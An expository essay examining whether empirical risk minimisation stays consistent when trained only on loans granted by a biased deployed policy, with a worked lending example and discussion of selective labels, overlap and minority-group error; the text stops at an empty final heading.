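# Empirical risk minimisation on data from a biased deployed policy, and its link to minority-group error

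## What does empirical risk minimisation promise, and under what assumptions?

A lender that wants to predict who will repay can learn only from the loans it has already granted. It knows the income, employment and credit history of rejected applicants, but not whether they would have repaid. Banks, courts and insurers train predictive models on records of this kind, usually by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM takes a set of candidate predictors, computes each one's average error on the recorded cases, and keeps the predictor with the lowest.

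Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is consistent if the predictor it chooses approaches the best one available as data accumulate. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that records produced under a non-optimal decision rule violate an assumption on which ERM's consistency depends. They added that this "may also be one reason" why predictive errors are often larger for minority groups.

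### Loss, risk and consistency

Each past case consists of features x, which the lender knew at the time of the application, and an outcome y, here 1 for repayment and 0 for default. A predictor f turns x into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ measures how bad that prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Squared loss, (y − f(x))², is common for predictors that output a probability. A predicted repayment probability of 0.8 gives a squared loss of 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if the borrower defaults.

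The target population is everyone to whom the lender will apply the predictor, in this case all loan applicants. Write P for the joint distribution of features and outcomes in that population. The risk of f is its average loss there:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) follows P.

For an applicant the lender would reject, Y has to mean what would happen if the lender granted the loan. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) defines the outcome this way, as the result of one specified action that is the same for the whole population. Without some such convention, the risk over all applicants has no definite value.

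Nobody knows P, so nobody can compute R(f). The lender can compute the average loss on its n training cases, the empirical risk:

Rₙ(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

ERM selects, from a fixed class F of predictors, the one with the smallest Rₙ. Call it fₙ. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, presented this swap of a computable average for an unknown one as a general principle, with least squares and maximum likelihood as instances of it. He then asked whether the risk of fₙ converges to the lowest risk in the class, and how fast. Consistency is the property that it does converge. For von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, that means a limit in probability: for every margin ε > 0,

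Pr[R(fₙ) − min R(f) > ε] → 0 as n → ∞, with the minimum taken over F.

ERM's guarantee compares the learned predictor with the best predictor in F, which may be a poor one. Given enough data, a lender that uses ERM and considers only income cut-offs will end up with the best such cut-off, even if income is a bad guide to repayment. This dependence on the chosen class is central to Sterkenburg's (2023) account of ERM's justification in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*.

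The theorems hold for any distribution P, however noisy the outcomes, but they require the training cases to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from P. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls this assumption essential and notes disagreement over how often real data satisfy it. Grünwald thinks it may be quite realistic in some situations, while Shafer is more sceptical. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as a clear violation. Because laboratory tests are expensive, chemists know the relevant properties of rather few compounds, and they chose those compounds carefully. A loan is also an expensive way to test whether an applicant will repay, and lenders lend mostly to applicants who look promising.

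### Why a low training error is a good sign

Take a single predictor that the lender fixed before looking at any data. Its losses on n i.i.d. cases are n independent draws of a quantity whose mean is R(f), so by the law of large numbers their average Rₙ(f) converges to R(f). Hoeffding's inequality gives the speed. If losses lie between 0 and 1,

Pr[|Rₙ(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε] ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

With 10,000 cases, the measured error of this one predictor lies within about 0.014 of its true risk with probability at least 95%.

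ERM, however, chooses its predictor after seeing the data, and a predictor can fit the data best by luck. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf construct an extreme case. Features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is +1 from one half upwards and −1 below. One predictor memorises the label of every training case and outputs +1 for everything else. Its training error is zero, so ERM may well select it, yet it errs on half of all new cases however large the sample grows. The law of large numbers does not apply to this predictor because it was built from the sample.

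What rescues ERM is uniform convergence, the condition that the measured errors of all predictors in the class approach their true risks together:

Pr[max |Rₙ(f) − R(f)| > ε] → 0 as n → ∞, with the maximum taken over F.

For a class of m predictors, uniform convergence follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that at least one of m measurements is off by ε or more is no greater than the sum of the m separate probabilities, which is at most 2m·exp(−2nε²). For an infinite class, a measure of the class's flexibility replaces m. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible combination. A class that can memorise anything has an infinite VC dimension, so the argument fails for it. Vapnik stresses that uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent.

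The rest is short. Suppose every measured error in the class lies within ε of the truth, and let g be the best predictor in the class. Then

R(fₙ) ≤ Rₙ(fₙ) + ε ≤ Rₙ(g) + ε ≤ R(g) + 2ε.

The first and last inequalities follow from uniform convergence, applied to fₙ and g respectively. The middle one holds because fₙ minimises training error, so g's training error can't be lower. The true error of fₙ is therefore within 2ε of the best in the class.

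For example, suppose a lender compares 1,000 candidate rules on 10,000 i.i.d. cases, with losses between 0 and 1. Setting 2 × 1,000 × exp(−20,000ε²) equal to 0.05 gives ε² = ln(40,000)/20,000, or ε ≈ 0.023. With probability at least 95%, all 1,000 measured errors are within about 0.023 of their true values, and the rule that ERM selects has a risk within about 0.046 of the best of the thousand. The number of rules has little effect because it enters through a logarithm, so a million rules would raise ε only to 0.030. The number of cases matters more, since halving the margin takes four times as many.

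*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the finite case because it captures the main statistical mechanism, but concedes that a finite list of rules is a poor description of a neural network with real-valued weights. A deeper doubt, which Sterkenburg acknowledges in his earlier paper, is that the theory seems unable to explain why deep networks generalise as well as they do. That puzzle concerns success on new cases of the same sort as the training data, so solving it would not by itself justify expecting success on cases of a different sort.

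The same inequalities also imply that the training error of the selected rule is close to its true risk. Sterkenburg describes this as "what you see is what you get", a phrase taken from the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin. If every rule in the lender's class predicts badly, the lender will probably learn this from the training error. When the i.i.d. assumption fails, the selected rule may predict badly without the training error showing it, because a rule can then score well on the lender's records and badly on its applicants.

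### What lies outside the guarantee

Each step above assumes that the training losses have mean R(f), which is true only if the cases come from P. If they come from another distribution, Q, the algebra is the same, but every R now stands for average loss under Q, and ERM approaches the best predictor for Q. More data brings ERM closer to that predictor. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019) point out in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* that a large training set does not by itself remove problems of representativeness.

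ERM's theorems give no guarantee about the population that Q leaves out. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, observe that formal justifications of ERM depend on the training distribution being the one on which the rule will operate, and that learning is impossible if the two have no link. One of their examples is a commercial model that warns hospitals of sepsis. Its developer reported a ranking score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while outside researchers measured 0.63 on patients at Michigan Medicine. A predictor may still perform well on a new population, and some further conditions guarantee that it will, but the consistency theorem does not supply those conditions.

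Risk is an average over the whole target population, so a low overall risk can hide a high error rate in one group. If a minority makes up 20% of applicants, an overall error rate of 10% is compatible with 5% for the majority and 30% for the minority. Even unlimited i.i.d. data may not help. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a population with two overlapping groups and only two candidate predictors, "always yes" and "always no". A third of the people belong only to the first group, and half of their outcomes are yes. Another third belong to both groups, and two thirds of their outcomes are yes. The remaining third belong only to the second group, and all their outcomes are no. "Always yes" is the better predictor for the first group and "always no" for the second. Over the whole population, 39% of outcomes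 are yes, so ERM is consistent and, with enough data, chooses "always no". That predictor is wrong for 58% of the first group, while "always yes" would have been wrong for 42%.

Protecting each group requires a different guarantee. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, studies predictors whose excess loss in every group, weighted by the group's share γ of the population, is at most ε. The excess loss within a group can therefore be as large as ε/γ. At ε = 0.046, the limit is 0.23 for a group with a 20% share, but it exceeds 1 for a group with a 4% share and so rules out nothing. The ordinary ERM bound is weaker still because it has no terms for groups. Errors can therefore differ between groups even when the data are fully representative, so a gap does not prove that the data were collected badly.

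### A lender with 1,000 applicants

A policy is a rule that assigns each applicant a probability of acceptance based on recorded features. The deployed policy, π₀, is the rule, human or automatic, in force while the records accumulated. Kilbertus and colleagues judge a policy by its utility. A loan contributes 1 − c if the borrower repays and −c if the borrower defaults, and a refusal contributes nothing, where c is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the lender's costs. A loan to someone who repays with probability p is therefore worth p − c on average. Without fairness constraints, the optimal policy, π∗, is to lend exactly when p is at least c.

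The accepted cases are those that received the positive decision and so have an outcome. Machine-learning researchers call recorded outcomes labels, and call outcomes that exist only after a particular decision selective labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that in lending, error measured on the available data is error among the accepted cases.

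D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a consultant to a microlending company. The records showed whether a borrower defaulted when the loan officers had lent and the model would have refused, but there was no outcome to check when the officers had refused and the model would have lent. The unlabelled cases can be most of the population. Mansouri counts 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012, of which 53,367 (about 14%) became loans with outcomes.

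The running example is a much smaller lender. It has 1,000 applicants in two groups, A and a minority B, and records each applicant's group and whether their credit score is high or low. Lending pays if the repayment probability is at least 0.7, so c = 0.7. A low score goes with a different repayment probability in each group, as it might if many members of B were reliable payers with short credit histories. The lender does not know the repayment probabilities in the table.

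| Applicants | Number | Repayment probability | Optimal policy | Deployed policy | Accepted cases | No outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high score | 600 | 0.9 | accept | accepts all | 600 | 0 |
| A, low score | 200 | 0.5 | reject | accepts half | 100 | 100 |
| B, high score | 50 | 0.9 | accept | accepts all | 50 | 0 |
| B, low score | 150 | 0.8 | accept | accepts a tenth | 15 | 135 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 765 | 235 |

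Within each row, the lender accepts applicants at random, so those it accepts and those it rejects are equally likely to repay. The deployed policy is still far from optimal. It loses money on the 100 low-scoring members of A it accepts and forgoes a profit on the 135 low-scoring members of B it rejects. If a repaid loan earns 0.3 and a default costs 0.7, the policy's expected utility is 111.5, compared with 145 for the optimal policy.

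The lender's records would show about 85% of loans repaid, compared with 80.5% if it had lent to everyone. Members of B make up 20% of applicants but only 8.5% of accepted cases (65 of 765). The distortion is greatest among low scorers, where B accounts for 150 of 350 applicants but only 15 of 115 accepted cases. What ERM learns from those 115 cases depends on whether the predictor takes group membership as an input.

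## Which part of the i.i.d. assumption does a deployed policy break?

The i.i.d. assumption requires training cases to be independent of one another and drawn from the target distribution P. When a lender applies one fixed policy to a stream of unrelated applicants, the cases are independent, but they don't come from P, because the people it lends to are a different mix from the people who apply. Kilbertus and colleagues make their claim about this setting, and their formula for the accepted cases shows which parts of the distribution change and which stay the same.

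### The distribution that a policy induces

Kilbertus and colleagues write group membership, z, separately from the other recorded features, x. The utility of a policy π is then

u(π) = E[π(accept | X, Z) · (P(Y = 1 | X, Z) − c)],

which is the chance of a loan times the expected profit on it, averaged over all applicants. A lender might want to count the refusal of a reliable payer as a loss, but it could not compute that term, because it never learns which refused applicants would have paid. The optimal policy is a threshold rule, with c as the threshold. If the lender also requires the groups to have equal acceptance rates, the best policy is still a threshold rule, but each group has its own threshold.

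To find the distribution of the accepted cases, let D = 1 mean that the lender accepts. Bayes' rule gives

P(X, Z, Y | D = 1) = P(D = 1 | X, Z, Y) · P(X, Z, Y) / P(D = 1).

The policy reads only x and z, so among applicants with the same x and z, future payers and future defaulters have the same chance of a loan. The first factor is therefore just π₀(accept | X, Z). Splitting P(X, Z, Y) into P(Y | X, Z) · P(X, Z) then gives the induced distribution, Q:

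Q(X, Z, Y) = P(Y | X, Z) · π₀(accept | X, Z) · P(X, Z) / P(D = 1).

The denominator is the overall acceptance rate. It is the same for everyone, so Kilbertus and colleagues leave it out and write "proportional to".

In the running example, the overall acceptance rate is 0.765. Each type of applicant's share of accepted cases is its share of applicants multiplied by its own acceptance rate and divided by 0.765. High scorers all get loans, so their share rises from 60% to 78.4% in A and from 5% to 6.5% in B. The share of low scorers falls from 20% to 13.1% in A and from 15% to 2.0% in B, where it is about an eighth of their share of applicants. In total, B makes up 8.5% of accepted cases.

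The deployed policy does not change the factor P(Y | X, Z). Low-scoring members of B repay 80% of the time under both P and Q, although there are very few of them under Q. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the distribution of features changes but the relation between features and outcome stays the same.

### Consistent, but for the wrong risk

If applicants arrive independently and the policy stays fixed, the accepted cases are i.i.d. draws from Q, so ERM is consistent for the risk under Q.

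Zadrozny (2004, *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*) and Chen, Li and Mao (2023, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*) both make this point about training on selected cases. For example, predicting that everyone repays is wrong for 19.5% of the lender's applicants but only 15.4% of its accepted cases, and data on more loans would not close that gap.

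*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a small construction to show that the chosen predictor can also be badly wrong. Everyone in the population has the good outcome, which in lending means repaying. Nine tenths of people have the feature x = −1 and one tenth have x = 1. The predictors are logistic curves, 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), with θ between 0 and some maximum B, so any θ that raises the predicted probability for one group lowers it for the other. Over the whole population, the best choice is θ = 0, which predicts 50% for everyone. But a lender that starts with a positive θ and accepts only people with θx ≥ 0 sees only those with x = 1, and on their records the loss keeps falling until θ reaches B. If B is 4, ERM predicts a 98% chance of repayment for one tenth of the population and 2% for the other nine tenths, although everyone would repay.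 The construction is contrived, since the class leaves out the negative values of θ that would fit the population better, but it proves that the θ learned from accepted people can be as far from the best θ for the whole population as the class allows.

### A policy that learns from its own records

Textbook accounts sometimes conflate independence with representativeness. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list independent sampling and a fixed distribution as separate assumptions, but they discuss their drug-discovery example under independence. The hand-picking of compounds in that example mainly makes the sample unrepresentative. Cases depend on one another only if something links them, as retraining does when earlier outcomes help decide whose outcomes the lender sees later.

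Suppose the lender grants ten loans to low-scoring members of B and stops lending to them if fewer than seven repay. Their true repayment probability is 0.8, so the lender has about a 12% chance of stopping. If it stops, its data show a repayment rate of at most 60%, and it never makes the loans that would correct this estimate. If at least seven repay, it keeps lending and the observed rate settles near 80%. Whether an eleventh such borrower appears in the data therefore depends on what the first ten did, even though the borrowers repay independently of each other.

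*Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues, 2021) gives two distinct reasons why ERM's guarantees fail for algorithms that revise their policy as outcomes come in. Any policy that responds to features causes covariate shift, and here the policy also changes in response to the data. The paper recovers guarantees by weighting each case by the inverse of its probability of selection at the time.

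For many lenders, the loss of independence is probably the smaller problem. Kilbertus and colleagues observe that updating a model after every decision is impractical, and that a decision-maker typically keeps one model for a period before replacing it. Within each period, the accepted cases are independent draws from that period's Q. Dependence arises when the lender pools records from several periods.

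### Decisions that used unrecorded information

The derivation of Q relied on the policy reading only x and z. That is a fair description of a scoring program. A loan officer who interviews applicants, or a judge who watches a defendant in court, knows things that never reach the dataset. In that case

P(Y | X, Z, D = 1) = P(Y | X, Z) · P(D = 1 | X, Z, Y) / P(D = 1 | X, Z),

and the last ratio need not equal 1. The outcome probability itself now differs between accepted cases and applicants with the same recorded features.

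In the running example, the lender accepts half of the low-scoring members of A at random. Suppose instead that its officers interview all 200 and can distinguish the 100 with a repayment probability of 0.75 from the 100 with a probability of 0.25. They lend only to the better hundred and earn a profit of 5. Because the officers chose skilfully, the low-scoring members of A in the records repay 75% of the time, above the 70% that the lender needs. A predictor trained on those records would recommend lending to all 200, but their true average is 50%, so the lender would lose 40.

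Medicine has the same problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the prediction of acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, from electrocardiograms. Only patients whom clinicians chose to test have a definite diagnosis. Clinicians may test patients with unremarkable traces because they suspect disease for reasons the electrocardiogram doesn't show. An unremarkable trace can therefore be associated with higher risk among tested patients, but not among untested ones.

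How much this matters depends on whether anyone can reconstruct what the decision-makers knew. Chen and colleagues show that a learner would have to adjust for unrecorded features as well as recorded ones, which it cannot do. Zadrozny argues that if selection depends on the outcome in ways the features don't capture, nobody can learn the relation between features and outcomes from the selected sample unless the variables that drove selection are available for everyone, including rejected cases. The practical advice is to record whatever the decision-makers look at. A model of a treatment's side effects, for example, should include everything doctors consult when choosing whom to treat, even if it has no direct bearing on side effects. Without such records, an analyst can usually get only a range of possible answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*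 (2026), which considers decision-makers such as judges, reaches exact answers only by assuming that selection depends on recorded features and that every kind of case has some chance of selection.

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021), the doctoral thesis that includes the 2020 paper, assumes no unobserved confounding, meaning that no hidden factor influences both the decision and the outcome. The original claim is therefore about covariate shift alone. Where people made the earlier decisions, as in bail and much of lending, the data may have problems beyond covariate shift.

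### Does it matter whether the policy is optimal?

Under the formula given by Kilbertus and colleagues, Q equals P exactly when π₀(accept | x, z) divided by the overall acceptance rate is 1 for every kind of applicant, which means that everyone has the same nonzero chance of a loan. This condition does not depend on how profitable the policy is, so the formula does not support their statement that the i.i.d. assumption fails if π₀ "is not optimal". The table compares the expected numbers under four policies for the lender's 1,000 applicants.

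| Policy | Utility | Accepted cases | B's share of accepted cases | Accepted cases follow P? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 145 | 800 | 25% | no |
| Deployed | 111.5 | 765 | 8.5% | no |
| Accept everyone | 105 | 1,000 | 20% | yes |
| Coin flip | 52.5 | 500 | 20% | yes |

The coin flip earns less than half as much as the deployed policy but produces a representative sample. Kilbertus and colleagues note a few pages after their claim that if every applicant has a one-half chance of acceptance, the induced distribution is P. They dismiss this policy as unacceptable in practice, since in court it would mean releasing defendants by coin toss, but it is still a counterexample to their claim. The optimal policy violates the assumption, as does any threshold rule that doesn't accept everyone. Here, its sample over-represents B and contains no low-scoring members of A.

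Optimality is the wrong condition because it depends on costs. A lender that accepts only high scorers follows the optimal policy if c is 0.85, but not if c is 0.7. It accepts the same cases either way, so the value of c cannot affect whether they are i.i.d. draws from P.

The optimal policy's records can also be unsafe to learn from. All its low-scoring borrowers belong to B, and 80% of them repay. A predictor trained on these records using the score but not the group would give every low scorer a repayment probability of 0.8. A lender relying on that predictor would start accepting the 200 low-scoring members of A, and the lender's utility would fall from 145 to 105.

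The deployed policy's non-optimality affects which outcomes are missing, but not whether the sample is representative. Mistaken acceptances lose money but produce outcomes the lender can observe. The policy loses 20 on its 100 loans to low-scoring members of A, and the lender can see from its books that half of those loans defaulted. Mistaken rejections produce no outcomes, so the lender has no record of the profit of 13.5 it forgoes by turning away 135 low-scoring members of B. Under the optimal policy, every missing outcome belongs to a kind of applicant the lender was right to refuse, so collecting it would not improve the policy.

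The relevant condition is therefore that the policy rejected some applicants it should have accepted, which is narrower than being non-optimal. Proposition 1 of the paper uses a condition of this kind for deterministic threshold rules. Kilbertus's thesis gives an extreme case, a racist initial policy that rejects everyone from one demographic group. The lender then has no data on that group, and nothing guarantees how a predictor will extrapolate to it. An overly lenient policy is also non-optimal, but it creates no such gap in the data.

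### From the 2019 wording to the final one

In a 2019 preprint, Kilbertus and colleagues wrote that if π₀ is not "perfect", standard learning-theory results for the empirical risk "do not hold (even asymptotically)". In the final 2020 version, they weakened this to the claim that the data violate the i.i.d. assumption behind ERM's consistency results. The thesis has the same wording as the final version.

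The final version improves on the preprint, which was wrong if taken literally, because the standard results do hold for a fixed policy, with Q in place of P. The final version says that a premise of the theorem is missing, which is correct for most policies. It leaves open whether the conclusion also fails, since ERM may still find the best predictor for P. According to *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information* (2023), a learner can in principle ignore selection that depends only on recorded features, but ERM is no longer consistent if the model is misspecified, meaning that no predictor in the class matches the true relation between features and outcomes.

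Later papers co-written by Isabel Valera, one of the original co-authors, no longer make the failure of the i.i.d. assumption depend on whether the policy is optimal. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, mention that the earlier policy may be biased and not optimal, but they state without conditions that a labelled case is "not an i.i.d. sample" from the true distribution. Valdrighi and colleagues describe the data as following the distribution of features and outcomes given acceptance, which is accurate for any policy, including one that accepts people at random.

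The remark about minorities did not change between the preprint and the final version. For the pattern of larger errors, both versions cite only a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Neither version derives the link from the formula for Q, which has no term specific to minorities. The formula reduces the share of any kind of applicant whom the policy accepts at a below-average rate, including low-scoring members of the majority in the running example.

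## When does learning from accepted cases still give the right predictor?

The best predictor for the accepted cases (Q) can also be the best for all applicants (P), even when Q and P differ greatly. Lenders who train only on loans with known outcomes rely on this. Their practice is also called "known good-bad" (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*). Given enough data, it is safe when three conditions all hold. Below, p(x, z) means P(Y = 1 | x, z), the true repayment probability of applicants with features x in group z.

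- Selection on recorded features: among applicants with the same x and z, acceptance tells nothing more about the outcome, so P(Y = 1 | x, z, D = 1) = p(x, z).
- Overlap: every kind of applicant in the target population has some chance of acceptance, so π₀(accept | x, z) > 0.
- A rich class: the set of candidate predictors, F, contains p(x, z) itself.

Statisticians call outcomes that satisfy the condition on selection "missing at random", a confusing name because the policy may be entirely systematic. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a paper on credit scoring, distinguishes "missing at random" from "missing completely at random", where the lender accepts people by lottery.

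### A shifted distribution alone does not defeat ERM

Take one kind of applicant with repayment probability p, and suppose the predictor outputs f for them. The expected squared loss is

E[(f − Y)² | x, z] = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the same for every predictor, and the other term is zero only when f = p. Selection on recorded features makes p the same among accepted cases as among applicants. Averaging over the accepted cases therefore gives

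R_Q(f) = E_Q[p(1 − p)] + E_Q[(f − p)²].

A rich class contains the predictor f = p, which makes the last term zero. Every minimiser of R_Q therefore equals p wherever there are accepted cases, which, with overlap, means wherever there are applicants. Every minimiser of R_Q then also minimises R_P, because the policy changes how much weight each kind of applicant gets in the average, and a predictor that is best for each kind separately is best under any weights.

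When selection depends only on recorded features, the best unrestricted decision rule for the accepted cases is also the best for the target population. Kallus and Zhou (2018) state this result for any loss function in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, proves it for log loss, the loss used in logistic regression, and credits Hidetoshi Shimodaira with the first analysis, in 2000.

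The argument so far concerns exact minimisers, whereas ERM only approaches one. The gap closes if acceptance rates stay above some minimum. Let M be the largest value of P(x, z)/Q(x, z), which equals the overall acceptance rate divided by the lowest acceptance rate of any kind of applicant. Then

E_P[(f − p)²] ≤ M · E_Q[(f − p)²].

In the running example, M is 0.765/0.1, or 7.65. As the number of loans grows, the right-hand side goes to zero under ERM, so the left-hand side does too. The lender does not sample from P, as Kilbertus and colleagues identified, but this does not by itself make ERM inconsistent.

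Training on accepted cases does make learning slower. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove that when the class contains the truth, the excess loss of ERM with log loss on the target population shrinks in proportion to Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n. Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and target distributions, which measure how precisely one case from each would determine the model's parameters, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a lender that estimates a separate repayment probability for each of the four kinds of applicant, the trace reduces to the sum of P/Q over the four kinds. This sum is 10.7 under the deployed policy and would be 4 with a representative sample, so the lender needs about 2.7 times as many loans for the same accuracy. Ge and colleagues also show that,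 up to a constant factor, no other algorithm can do better from the same data.

### When the class is too small

If a lender's predictor uses the score but not the group, it must give all low scorers the same prediction. Under squared loss, the best prediction for the population is the average repayment rate across all low-scoring applicants. Group A has 200 of them with a repayment rate of 0.5, and group B has 150 with a rate of 0.8, so the average is 220/350, or 0.629. The lender accepted 100 of those from A and 15 of those from B, so ERM learns the average for these accepted applicants, which is 62/115, or 0.539.

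Both numbers are below the required 0.7, so the error does not change any decision here. It would if the lender needed only 60% of loans repaid. The lender would then accept all 350 low scorers if it used the population figure, for an expected profit of 10, but refuse them if it used the learned figure.

The error arises because the deployed policy treats low scorers in A and B differently, but the predictor does not take group as an input. Had the lender accepted low scorers from both groups at the same rate, their mix among the loans would have matched their mix among applicants, and the same group-blind predictor would have learned 0.629. One could equally describe the problem as a failure of selection on recorded features, with the score as the only feature. Accepted low scorers repay at 0.539, whereas rejected ones would repay at 0.672. Because this lender also recorded the group, it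 can still correct the mix by weighting.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how often real predictors are in this position. Zadrozny sorted learning methods by whether selection on features still affects them as the training data grows without limit, and she classed logistic regression as unaffected. In her illustration, she drew 1,000 points from a true logistic curve and then selected mainly those with high x, which left the fitted curve unchanged. She also trained several methods on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, after making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. As the training sets grew, the gap in error between biased and unbiased sets narrowed for logistic regression but not for soft-margin support vector machines, which look for a dividing line and tolerate some errors. Naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent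 of one another given the outcome, got worse as the biased training set grew. Decision trees did well, although her analysis had classed them as affected.

In *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, Fan, Davidson and colleagues, including Zadrozny herself, replied that learning methods can't be sorted into those that selection affects and those it doesn't, because the answer depends on the dataset. A method escapes the effect of selection if its class contains the true model for that dataset, and otherwise it may not. For example, logistic regression is safe when the true function is logistic, while a decision tree can only approximate a slanted boundary in steps. Fan and colleagues see no complete way to check whether a class contains the true model in problems such as mortgage applications, where nobody knows the true function.

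I think that is the right reading of the proof too, and it limits a piece of received wisdom in credit scoring.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* repeats a claim from earlier work that logistic regression needs no bias correction when outcomes are missing at random. The claim holds only if the probability of repayment is a logistic function of the recorded features.

Ge and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that today's large models have so many parameters that their classes nearly contain the truth, which would make the favourable case the usual one. But this helps only where there are accepted cases to learn from.

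### When the lender never accepts some kinds of applicant

If the lender stops accepting any low-scoring members of B, all its low-scoring borrowers come from A, so a group-blind predictor learns a repayment probability of 0.5 for every low scorer. This is wrong for the 150 low scorers in B, who would repay at a rate of 0.8, and it would still be wrong after ten million loans.

Adding the group as an input may not help. If the lender estimates each kind of applicant separately, every number between 0 and 1 for low-scoring members of B fits the records equally well, so the prediction is whatever the software uses by default. A more common choice is a logistic model with one term for the score and one for the group. High scorers in both groups repay at 0.9, so the fitted group term is zero, and the model again predicts 0.5 for low-scoring members of B. The model fits all three accepted kinds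 of applicant perfectly, so the lender could not detect the problem from the training error.

Extrapolation of this sort sometimes works. The theorem of Ge and colleagues does not require P/Q to be bounded. If the true curve belongs to a small class, data from part of the range can determine the whole curve, much as two points determine a straight line. In effect, the lender replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption about the curve's shape. If the class is flexible enough to avoid that assumption, data from accepted cases do not determine the curve in the gap.

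Gaps are hard to avoid because any fixed cut-off that rejects somebody creates one, and human decisions create them too. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, say overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because the cases that experts find easiest to reject never produce an outcome. For example, a defendant arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial, so no amount of court data would show how such defendants behave on bail.

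De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether a model trained only on investigated cases fails on the rest, using data on 47,305 children from calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there learn whether a child later leaves the home only if they investigate the call. In a partly artificial version of the data, the researchers kept the real decisions and outcomes only for calls that staff were very likely to investigate, and labelled every other call "not investigated, no removal". A model trained on the investigated calls predicted poorly for the calls that the simulated staff had correctly screened out. With the real decisions, the model gave low risks to calls that staff would confidently have screened out, so its predictions largely matched their judgment. The simulation shows that this failure can happen, but the real data gave little sign of it, and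 a match between model and staff doesn't establish that either is right.

Recording more about each applicant makes selection on recorded features more plausible, but it makes overlap less plausible. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) explains that richer features come closer to predicting the decision perfectly for at least some people. If a lender records everything its officers look at, those records may completely determine the officers' decisions, in which case overlap fails.

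### When decisions depend on unrecorded traits

Now suppose the officers can see something about low-scoring members of B that the dataset doesn't record, such as a steady history of paying rent. Half of the 150 have this trait and repay at a rate of 0.95. The other half repay at 0.65, so the average is still 0.8. The officers lend only to the half with the trait. ERM then learns 0.95 for all 150, even though every kind of applicant the dataset distinguishes still has accepted cases and the lender can use any model class, however rich.

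This error makes the group look better than it is, as it did when the officers interviewed low-scoring members of A. The direction of the error depends on how well the officers judge the trait. If they had misread it and lent only to the other half, ERM would have learned 0.65, and the model would have refused everyone.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove a theorem about the flattering case. Their decision-makers judge each person's chances well, using some information missing from the data, but hold one group to a higher standard out of prejudice. In lending terms, an officer who requires a repayment probability of c from most applicants requires c + τ from members of the disfavoured group. The average repayment probability among those accepted never falls as the threshold rises, so the more prejudiced the officer, the better the group looks in the records. In the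 running example, a threshold of 0.6 would admit all 150 low-scoring members of B, and ERM would learn the correct value of 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 admits only the stronger half, and ERM learns 0.95. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". They derive it for police searches and extend it to loans and hiring.

The result disappears if the analyst trains the model to imitate the officers' decisions or counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. In both cases, the model reproduces the officers' prejudice instead. Rambachan and Roth also warn that the pattern may differ if officers act on stereotypes rather than judging applicants accurately but applying a higher bar.

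Unrecorded information probably matters in lending. *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019) calls this the most plausible assumption, because bank advisers can draw on useful information that the scoring data omit. Kallus and Zhou consider the assumption of selection on recorded features appropriate for their examples, but they point out that applicants also select themselves. Someone with a better offer elsewhere may turn the loan down, and creditworthy people probably get more such offers.

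Direct evidence is scarce because it requires outcomes for people the lender rejected. *A case study of reject inference* (Gayler, 2017) used credit-bureau records to see how rejected applicants performed elsewhere. Accepted and rejected applicants with the same score had very different outcomes, so extrapolating from the accepted ones was "likely to be quite wrong". The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show why the outcomes differed. A single score leaves out much of what a lender records, so the gap could come from recorded features that the score summarises badly as well as from unrecorded ones.

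### What Proposition 1 proves

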